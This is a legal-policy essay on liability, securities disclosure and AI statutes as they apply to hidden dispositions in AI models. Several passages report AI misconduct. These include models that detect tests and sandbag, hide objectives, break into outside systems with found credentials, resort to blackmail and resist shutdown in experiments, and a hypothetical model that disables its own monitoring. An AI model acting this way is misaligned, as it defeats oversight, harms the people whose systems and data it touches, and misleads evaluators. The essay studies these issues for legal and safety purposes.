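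A product can still be defective even if it rarely fails. The Dutch court found the blood defective at a risk of one in a million. The comparison with chatbots isn't exact, because people know that chatbots make mistakes. A wrong date in an answer about history is probably not a defect, but encouraging someone to starve herself is different, and a small notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would be unlikely to change that. Burton thought public acceptance would need at least publicity, and probably express warnings, and that even those might not be enough.

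### What changes in December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will replace the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by that date stay under the old directive.

The new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's introduction also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software only when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a developer that gives its model away as part of one is still covered.

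The 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps the development risks defence but extends the period over which the state of knowledge is assessed. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if, among other things, it can supply software updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps control for as long as it offers the model.

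Suppose a developer releases a model in January with a disposition of a kind nobody has seen before. The model injures one user in February, researchers publish a way to detect the disposition in April, and the unchanged model injures a second user in June. Under the old directive, the developer could use the defence against both users, because only what could be known at release in January counted. Under the new directive, the defence should succeed only against the first user, because by June the developer could have discovered the problem.

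Because Article 11 joins the two periods with "or", a developer might argue that it need only prove its case for the release date. That reading would make the added words almost pointless, and it fits badly with Article 7, under which safety is judged as of the moment the product leaves the manufacturer's control. The new text doesn't settle the older dispute about blood and bottles, since it doesn't specify whether "the defectiveness could be discovered" refers to the individual item or to products of that kind.

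A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If a future model became dangerously sycophantic after an update, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, its developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the version it launched was safer.

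### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, an injured person who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include test results, transcripts and flags from automated monitors. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who might otherwise receive several million lines of logs.

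If the developer doesn't disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product is defective. A developer that never ran a test hasn't failed to disclose the result, because there is none. But it gains little from not testing, because the development risks defence doesn't excuse a developer's own ignorance.

The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but other presumptions in the directive can help her. The court must presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, which could include rules in the EU's AI Act, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely.

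The developer can try to rebut all of these presumptions. If it can't, it can still use the development risks defence, but it would have to prove that no accessible method anywhere could have revealed the disposition. The defence will probably fail if the claimant's expert can reproduce the behaviour with a technique published before the injury. The court would still have to decide whether that technique could have exposed the disposition to someone who didn't know what to look for.

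### Differences between countries

Member states can still make developers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. They may keep existing rules that do this if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the rules serve a public interest and are proportionate. A parliament could, for example, withdraw the defence for chatbots that give medical advice. Germany already has a separate liability regime for licensed medicines that does not allow the defence, so a German patient may have a stronger claim over a medicine's undiscoverable side effect than over a medical chatbot's undiscoverable behaviour.

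Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Legal 500's *Germany product liability*, a guide for lawyers, describes the German implementing act as a draft. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone. She would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

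### Which harms are left out?

The European Union's new rules cover death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. They also cover damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. A user could claim if a chatbot's flattery contributed to a diagnosed psychiatric illness, but not if it only persuaded him to make a bad investment.

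The directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim for its compromised systems. It also covers discrimination only if it causes one of the listed kinds of damage. A job applicant rejected by a biased system has usually lost an opportunity, which is not on the list.

The right to compensation also expires, normally ten years after the product went on the market or was substantially modified. The limit is twenty-five years if an injury is slow to appear, but it is not extended if only the disposition is slow to appear. Someone whom a model injures after the ten years have passed is too late to claim, even if nobody could have known about the disposition earlier.

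The Commission tried to fill some of these gaps with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies and rejected job applicants therefore depend on other laws, such as national rules on negligence, contract and discrimination, which vary between member states.

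National negligence law can still be demanding. The girl in the bottle case also claimed damages for pain and suffering, which in Germany then required proof of fault. The BGH sent this claim back to the lower court because it doubted that the bottler had checked its bottles properly. Inspectors had to check 15,000 bottles an hour, or about four a second, for cleanliness, filling and labels as well as damage. If the bottler had not met its duty to check the condition of every bottle, it would have to prove that the chip had appeared after the bottle left its control. A court could take a similar view of an AI developer whose monitoring consisted of giving a handful of reviewers a million flagged transcripts.

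## What must a listed company tell investors about a risk it cannot measure?

Product law mostly compensates people after a product has hurt them. Securities law makes a company describe its risks in advance, but to people who buy its shares rather than those who use its products. Anthropic came under these rules in 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). It first had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of that statement is the prospectus, which gives buyers a description of the company and its risks.

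A company has to disclose only material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) told courts to weigh the probability of the event against its size. That is difficult for a latent disposition, because the developer may not know even roughly how probable the harm is. Suppose a disposition could destroy a fifth of the value of a developer worth $1 trillion. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected loss is $2 billion. If it is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $20 million, which hardly matters to a company of that size.

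### Known uncertainties

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the contents of company filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, and discourages warnings that could apply to any company. Item 303 of the same regulation requires management to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances.

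The First Circuit read a knowledge requirement into an earlier version of Item 105, though Item 105 itself doesn't use the word "known". AMAG Pharmaceuticals sold new shares in 2010 without telling investors about 23 reports of serious side effects from its anaemia drug. In 2013 the court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead because they had plausibly alleged that AMAG knew of the risk when it sold the shares. On this reading, a company that had received no such reports would not have had to disclose the risk.

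Item 303 requires more once a company knows that something may be wrong. Under the SEC's 1989 guidance, management first asks whether a known uncertainty is likely to become reality. If management can't tell, it must assume so and disclose the uncertainty unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. Ikanos, a chip maker, sold shares in 2006 while its biggest customers were complaining of defective chips. It didn't yet know how many chips were defective. The Second Circuit held in 2012 that investors could still sue, because the complaints alone could have been a known uncertainty.

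The weakness of a developer's tests can be a known uncertainty, even though an undiscovered disposition is not. A developer that knows its models sometimes recognise tests also knows that it can't say how much the tests have missed. Read literally, the 1989 guidance would require the developer to assume that the tests have missed something and work out what that could cost. A court might reply that Item 303 doesn't cover such general doubts, since every drug company knows its trials can miss rare side effects. The argument for disclosure is stronger if the developer has evidence about its own model, for example that the model behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

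Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?* that the SEC has declined to adopt AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on materiality instead.

### Silence, half-truths and opinions

Investors can't always sue when a company breaks these requirements. Macquarie Infrastructure owned tanks that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and it didn't mention in its filings that a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened the business. In 2018 it announced that customers were giving up storage, and its share price fell about 41%. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main anti-fraud rule, even if Item 303 required the company to disclose the information. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what the company left out. The court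 compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

So if a listed developer learned that its chatbot encouraged ill people to stop their treatment, and said nothing about safety, its investors would have no claim under that rule. The SEC could still act against it, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. If the developer had instead said that the chatbot passed its safety tests, knowing that none covered medical advice, the investors could argue that this was a half-truth.

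The law is stricter about registration statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the company left out something the rules required. It also makes the company liable for a false statement of material fact even if everyone there believed it. Suppose Anthropic had filed its prospectus in early August 2026 and stated as fact that its models had broken into outside systems three times. Its first search had missed a fourth case. If the difference was material, Anthropic would have been liable for the wrong number, even though nobody there knew it was wrong.

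A careful lawyer would therefore write "we have found three cases" or "we believe there were three". The Supreme Court considered statements of belief like the second in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors may reasonably assume that a company has some basis for its opinion. If Omnicare had never consulted a lawyer, or had known that the government disagreed with it, its statement could have misled them.

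A developer therefore has some reason to test its model before reassuring investors. The statement "We believe our model is safe" implies that the developer has done the testing a reasonable investor would expect. If it hasn't, the statement may mislead investors even if the developer knows of no danger. But the developer can easily avoid this problem by describing the tests it did run or by offering no opinion.

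### Risks that have already happened

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could gain improper access to its users' data. Investors sued, alleging that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed their suit to continue. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but then dismissed it without deciding the question. Other appeals courts take a narrower view of such claims.

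The Alphabet case is closer to what might happen with an AI model. In 2018, staff at Alphabet's subsidiary Google found that a bug in the social network Google+ had exposed private profile data to outside developers for about three years. Google had kept so few logs that investigators could check only the most recent two weeks. Google fixed the bug, and Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the investors' suit go ahead, reasoning that fixing the bug didn't remove the risk to a business that depended on users' trust. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

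By the same reasoning, a developer that retrains a model to remove a dangerous disposition might still have to tell investors about the disposition. A developer that has watched a model deceive people in a test would also take a risk by writing that models "could" do so. It could answer that the test was artificial and that the tested version never reached customers. Whether this makes the warning accurate would depend on how the warning is worded.

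Both lawsuits relied on what the company had already discovered. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company misled them deliberately or at least recklessly. A developer can therefore honestly write that its model "could" be deceptive as long as it hasn't looked for deception.

### Who has to investigate?

Section 11 does require some people to investigate. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are personally liable for false statements in a registration statement. They can escape liability by showing that they made a "reasonable investigation" and had good grounds to believe what the company wrote. The company has no such defence.

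In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court held that the underwriters for a builder of bowling alleys had not done enough by asking management sensible questions and accepting the answers. They should have checked those answers against documents such as contracts and minutes. If a developer states in its prospectus that it monitors most internal use of its models, its directors and underwriters should ask for the coverage figures. Few underwriters can judge an alignment audit, so they might hire someone who can. Directors don't have to investigate a part of the prospectus that rests on the authority of a named expert, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. An outside evaluator could be that expert, but it would then be liable for its part of the prospectus.

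The bank's investigation covers what the company wrote and what the rules required it to write. If the prospectus makes no claim about how a model treats suicidal users, the bank usually has no reason to test this. Buyers have to sue within three years of the offering, which gives Anthropic's buyers until about November 2029. Damages depend on how much value the shares have lost, so a person injured by the model can recover under section 11 only if they also bought shares.

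Directors also have a duty that continues after the sale. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, including Anthropic, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces. The duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, and shareholders who sue over it rarely win.

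*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception, at least at the early stage of the case. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Tests had found contamination at its plants before the outbreak, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream and let the shareholders' case go ahead. In 2021 another Delaware court let a case by Boeing shareholders go ahead after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million.

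The behaviour of its models is probably at least as important to an AI developer as clean ice cream is to Blue Bell. Directors who never asked how their company tests its models would risk liability. But directors who receive a safety report every quarter have probably done their duty even if the underlying tests are poor, because they are liable only for bad faith. Delaware courts have also mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law, and are reluctant to punish directors for ordinary business risks. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed federal safety rules, whereas AI developers have far fewer rules to break. Any money that shareholders win in such a case normally goes to the company.

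### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. Wang and Soni of Reuters described a version of the prospectus in September. Anthropic filed a public version on 26 October, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that it filed an amended one in early November.

The risk section grew with each version. It took up roughly 80 of 261 pages in September and 93 of 335 in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though its share of the document fell from 31% to 28%. In November it reached 97 pages, according to NDTV Profit, and Anthropic added the summary that the SEC requires when a risk section is longer than 15 pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used about 38 pages.

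In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that its models' potential awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that it might not discover these until after they had caused a serious incident in a released model. This is close to an admission that its models may have latent dispositions, although Anthropic was writing about capabilities.

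The filed version seems to keep the first point. According to *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, Anthropic tells investors that some models change their behaviour when they detect a test, and that its most capable models have become better at hiding objectives that differ from the ones it gave them. Press accounts of the filed version describe a slightly different warning about late discovery. Anthropic says it may notice a major acceleration in AI development only after it has happened, because it tracks progress with indicators that lag behind. CBS News quotes a related warning that Claude could pass flaws on to later models, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

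IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports a more useful admission, that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. This describes a particular gap in one company's work, which a statement that AI is dangerous does not.

The filed version also gives details of the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which involved four models and sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A partner had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions indicated they had no access. One early model, faced with a task it could not complete, used a password it had found to become an administrator of someone else's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private information.

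Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes these incidents as previously undisclosed. That seems to be a mistake, since Anthropic had announced the break-ins in July and September, though some details may have been new.

Anthropic told investors that its investigation found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. Under *Omnicare*, that statement implies that the investigation was capable of finding such evidence. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts supports the statement much better than its first scan would have.

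Press accounts disagree about how Anthropic's prospectus presents its models' attempts at self-preservation. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the prospectus describes blackmail and resistance to shutdown as risks of future systems and does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. NDTV Profit and Diario Popular both report that Anthropic describes such behaviour as already seen in tests. The difference matters after the Facebook and Alphabet cases, because Claude models had resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's own experiments. Even if the prospectus were ambiguous, investors would struggle to show that it misled them, since Anthropic had already published those experiments.

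The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, complains instead that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot", treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and mentions existential risk only briefly. The filing has more than 90 pages of risks, but most of those pages concern things like competition, computing costs and lawsuits. The warnings didn't put off investors, who by the fourth day of the sales campaign had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling.

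### Comparing filings with incidents

We can't judge how well disclosure works in general from one company's prospectus. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm between 2016 and September 2026, along with 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that supplied or used the systems. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after.

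| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of system failures (security vulnerabilities, false information and unreliable performance), but in only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. The researchers think this is because a system failure costs the company money, while harm to society rarely gives anyone a claim against the company. The share of incidents whose type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

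The 67% doesn't include misaligned behaviour, which the study puts in a separate category. Many of the harms a sycophantic chatbot can cause probably fit best in another category, unsafe use and overreliance. Tesla discloses risks of this type for its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly don't disclose them for their chatbots.

Disclosure looks better in the study than it was, partly because a company gets credit for any warning of the right type, however vague. The researchers had two AI models check 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after the incident. One model judged that only 46 of the warnings described the harm for the same kind of system or use, and 26 of those 46 came from Tesla. The study is strict in one respect, because a company that warned of a different AI harm gets no credit. But even if any AI warning had counted,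 about a quarter of the incidents would still have had none.

The sample also has gaps. The incident databases rely on news coverage, so they favour large companies and harms that journalists notice. The sample excludes OpenAI and, for the period of the study, Anthropic, because private companies don't file with the SEC. Claude models did most of the sorting, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The study also leaves out dispositions that haven't hurt anyone yet, because it counts only incidents.

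### Does a general warning inform anyone?

In its annual report of January 2024, Alphabet warned that its AI work could lead to "harmful content" and that it might not find every failure "before they arise". That November, its Gemini chatbot told a student who had asked for homework help, "Please die." The study counts this as a success because Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk. In its next annual report, the company added violations of publicity rights to its list of AI risks but did not change what it said about harmful content.

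Alphabet's warning would have been equally true of a model with no dangerous disposition. A warning is informative only if a company is more likely to give it when the danger is real.

The evidence suggests that most AI warnings fail this test. Only 13% of the companies in the study disclosed any AI harm at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 57% did by the third quarter of 2026. Most of them started at about the same time, and only 6% of their new types of warning came within a year after an incident of that type at the company itself. In almost nine cases out of ten, companies responded to an incident by leaving an existing warning unchanged or revising it only in general terms.

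Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Earlier studies that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found a link between companies' warnings and later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to warn of cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed.

Companies have good reasons to keep adding warnings, because leaving one out can be expensive and an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. A 1995 federal law protects many of their forecasts from investor lawsuits if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. The law doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle there.

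An attentive reader can still learn something from small changes in wording. In January 2026 Meta wrote that its AI projects "may introduce" vulnerabilities. On 30 April it changed this to "have introduced", less than two weeks after hackers began tricking its AI support assistant into giving them other people's Instagram accounts. Meta didn't mention the hackers in that passage, so a reader would have had to compare the two filings and guess why the wording had changed. Investors may also take general warnings into account. Another study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk. Investors may already have allowed for the risk, or the companies that disclose most may be large ones that a single incident barely affects.

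Anthropic's sentence about evaluation awareness is better than Alphabet's warning. In it, Anthropic tells investors to put less trust in its own good test results, which it would have little reason to do if the sentence weren't true. But other leading developers have the same problem, so the sentence doesn't help an investor choose between them. The admission about gaps in monitoring could help if it included the percentage of internal use that the company monitors, because an investor would think differently about a company that monitors 99% and one that monitors half.

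A prospectus is public, but the company selects its contents for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus because the first says little about the risks to everyone else. This gap can be widest at the biggest companies, where the cost of even a serious injury is small compared with total revenue. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident named no harm from AI.

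## What do AI laws require developers to look for and disclose?

The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require AI developers to tell regulators, customers or the public about dangers their systems pose to people. Some of these laws require developers to search for the dangers first.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act and both versions of Colorado's law mainly concern AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other rules in the table cover only the most powerful general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

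| Law | Trigger words | What the developer must look for | What it must disclose | Who checks | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, before and after release | Risks and limitations, to businesses that use the system | Mostly the developer itself; national authorities can investigate | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
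| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | "possible systemic risks" | Very large-scale risks, harmful tendencies, unexpected behaviour | A report on each model and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code | 2 August 2025 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" | Discrimination, by implication | Risks of discrimination, to business users and the attorney general | Attorney general | Never |
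| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "known" | Nothing specific | Known limitations, risks and harmful uses, to business users | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Catastrophic risks, by a method the developer chooses and publishes | The method, summaries of results, critical incidents | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Much as in California | Much as in California | Attorney general and a new state office | 1 January 2027 |
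| Illinois, SB 315 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus an audit report | Independent auditor and attorney general | 1 January 2027; method and audits from 2028 |

The phrase "known or reasonably foreseeable" is little guide to how hard a developer must look for risks. Article 9 of the EU AI Act and Colorado's 2024 act use almost the same wording, but Article 9 expressly requires testing, whereas a Colorado court would have had to infer most of the duty to test from a general duty of care.

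### High-risk systems in Europe

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software gives lower scores to people over 50 who have taken a break from work. Nobody at the company knows this. The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, so Article 9 of the Act applies.

Age discrimination is an obvious danger of hiring software, so it is a reasonably foreseeable risk to applicants' fundamental rights. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to analyse that risk and test the software before selling it. A simple test would use pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's age, including some pairs with career breaks. A developer that never ran any test of this kind has probably broken Article 9 even if its software turns out to be fair, because the article requires developers to investigate.

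The law is less clear about what the developer must do if the software penalises only a rare combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features of a CV produce 1,024 combinations, which a computer could test overnight, but thirty produce more than a billion. The European Commission's text requires test thresholds that are "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, but it doesn't specify when the developer may stop searching. The article *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting some of the Act's requirements to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Under that approach, a developer of hiring software would have to search further than a developer of software that sorts office supplies.

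If no test could have revealed the disposition before release, the developer hasn't broken the duty to identify foreseeable risks. But Article 9 also requires it to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", based on data it collects after release, and that phrase isn't limited to foreseeable risks. For example, a year of real rankings might show a pattern among older applicants that tests with invented CVs had missed.

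Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or by providing adequate technical information. A developer that never looked for a risk has a weak argument that it couldn't find and reduce it, because it had no way of knowing whether the risk was reducible. Even if nobody can find a disposition today, the developer could still provide information, for example by telling employers that it hasn't tested the software on CVs in Polish. Article 13 requires instructions to cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and a gap in testing may well be one.

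These duties were due to apply to hiring software from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### The most capable models in Europe

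Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The law presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer's main duties are to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, assess and reduce possible systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer must investigate even if no one suspects a problem.

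Article 55 of the EU AI Act is short. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the article in another adequate way.

A developer that signs the Code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible systemic risks, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses. The sycophancy of the GPT-4o update probably wasn't harmful manipulation in the Code's sense, which involves a strategic effort to distort what people believe or do. But public mental health is among the examples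 a developer must draw on for its own list, so it would have to consider whether flattery could be a systemic risk, though it might reasonably conclude that it wasn't.

The Code also requires developers to examine a model's propensities, which Samwald and colleagues define as its inclinations or tendencies to behave in certain ways, a definition very close to that of a disposition. Their examples include discriminatory bias, lawlessness, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI models. Developers must also run open-ended tests to look for "unexpected behaviours", so testing only for dangers they have already named would not meet the requirement.

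The Code also sets standards for test quality. The developer has to show that its results are relevant to real use, and must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. It must also test the model with tools and software that match those customers are likely to use. If customers give a model coding work that lasts for days, tests made up of single questions are inadequate.

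"State of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond what developers generally accept as best practice, so a developer can't excuse a missing test by pointing out that its competitors don't run it. However, the Code adjusts scrutiny to the size of the risk, which leaves some room for argument about whether a developer must look for a disposition that only a very expensive search would find.

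Independent outsiders must normally test the model too. They need adequate time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases, and adequate access. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal activity, its chain of thought, relevant training data and a version with few safeguards. The unsuccessful fourth team in the hidden-objective experiment had far less access. The developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

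A more worrying exception lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a systemic risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no change in the model that could foreseeably make it materially more dangerous. A small update could meet these conditions and still contain a new disposition if the developer doesn't know about it. The GPT-4o update was this kind of release. It changed how a familiar model behaved without making it much more capable.

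Developers have to leave a safety margin because no code can require them to find risks that no method can detect. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full behaviour and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. For example, Anthropic's first scan for break-ins missed one, which gave the company a reason to allow a wider margin.

A developer must also update its report on the model if a better testing method seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an updated report every six months anyway.

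The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see very little of it. Developers publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The public's other main source is outside researchers. Under the Code, developers must give some of them free access after release and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

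### What Colorado removed

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer of hiring software would have struggled to show reasonable care if it had never compared the scores of older and younger applicants. The act therefore implied a duty to investigate, though it left the choice of tests largely open.

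The businesses using the software had a more explicit duty. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that they would have had to complete an impact assessment covering the foreseeable risks of discrimination and their plans for monitoring the system. An employer might have found a disposition the developer had missed, because the employer would have seen how the software ranked real applicants.

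Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it. Industry had criticised the act, and xAI had challenged it in court with the support of the US Justice Department. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Ogletree Deakins points out that it also drops the duty to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination.

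Developers must still give business users documentation, but most of the important parts now have to cover only what is "known". PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* reports that developers must list only known harmful uses and describe the training data only "to the extent known".

SB 26-189 creates no general duty to investigate, so the developer of the hiring software doesn't have to disclose how the software treats older applicants until the developer learns of it. Unless the developer was wilfully blind, it doesn't matter whether a test would have cost $100 or $10 million, or would have been impossible.

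There may be a small exception for known gaps in testing. A developer that knows it has never tested CVs with career breaks arguably knows of a limitation, and a business deciding whether to buy the software would want to hear about it. The attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 and could settle the point. If the rules treat gaps in testing as known limitations, developers will have to disclose those gaps, which would give buyers useful information about dispositions the developers haven't found.

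Existing discrimination law still applies, so a developer might be liable for a discriminatory ranking that it had no duty to disclose, but only after the applicant has lost the job. According to ZwillGen, SB 26-189 doesn't cover most general-purpose chatbots, provided that their developers prohibit their use for important decisions in a usage policy and don't market them for that purpose.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay even this narrower law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override it.

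### California's self-written rules

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the assessments they carried out under the framework.

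SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that harms thousands of users one at a time doesn't meet this definition, so the law wouldn't have required OpenAI to look for sycophancy.

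"Foreseeable" is easier to apply under SB 53 than in tort law. The legislature named the evasion of control as a danger, so a developer can hardly argue that nobody could have anticipated it. "Material" is harder to apply because SB 53 sets no numerical threshold. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a thousand deaths might qualify.

SB 53 requires developers to investigate risks, but developers largely decide how far they must look. Suppose a new model tends to switch off its own monitoring during coding sessions that last more than a day. If the developer committed in its framework to testing long sessions and skipped those tests, it has broken SB 53, and would have done so even if the model lacked this tendency. If it committed only to short tests, it can probably comply without ever finding the problem.

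This freedom has some limits, because the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If standards bodies started to recommend testing long sessions, a developer would find it harder to defend a framework that didn't cover such sessions.

The required thresholds also concern capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, not dispositions. The framework must separately address risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That requirement comes closer to making developers search for dispositions, but the developer again decides what search to run.

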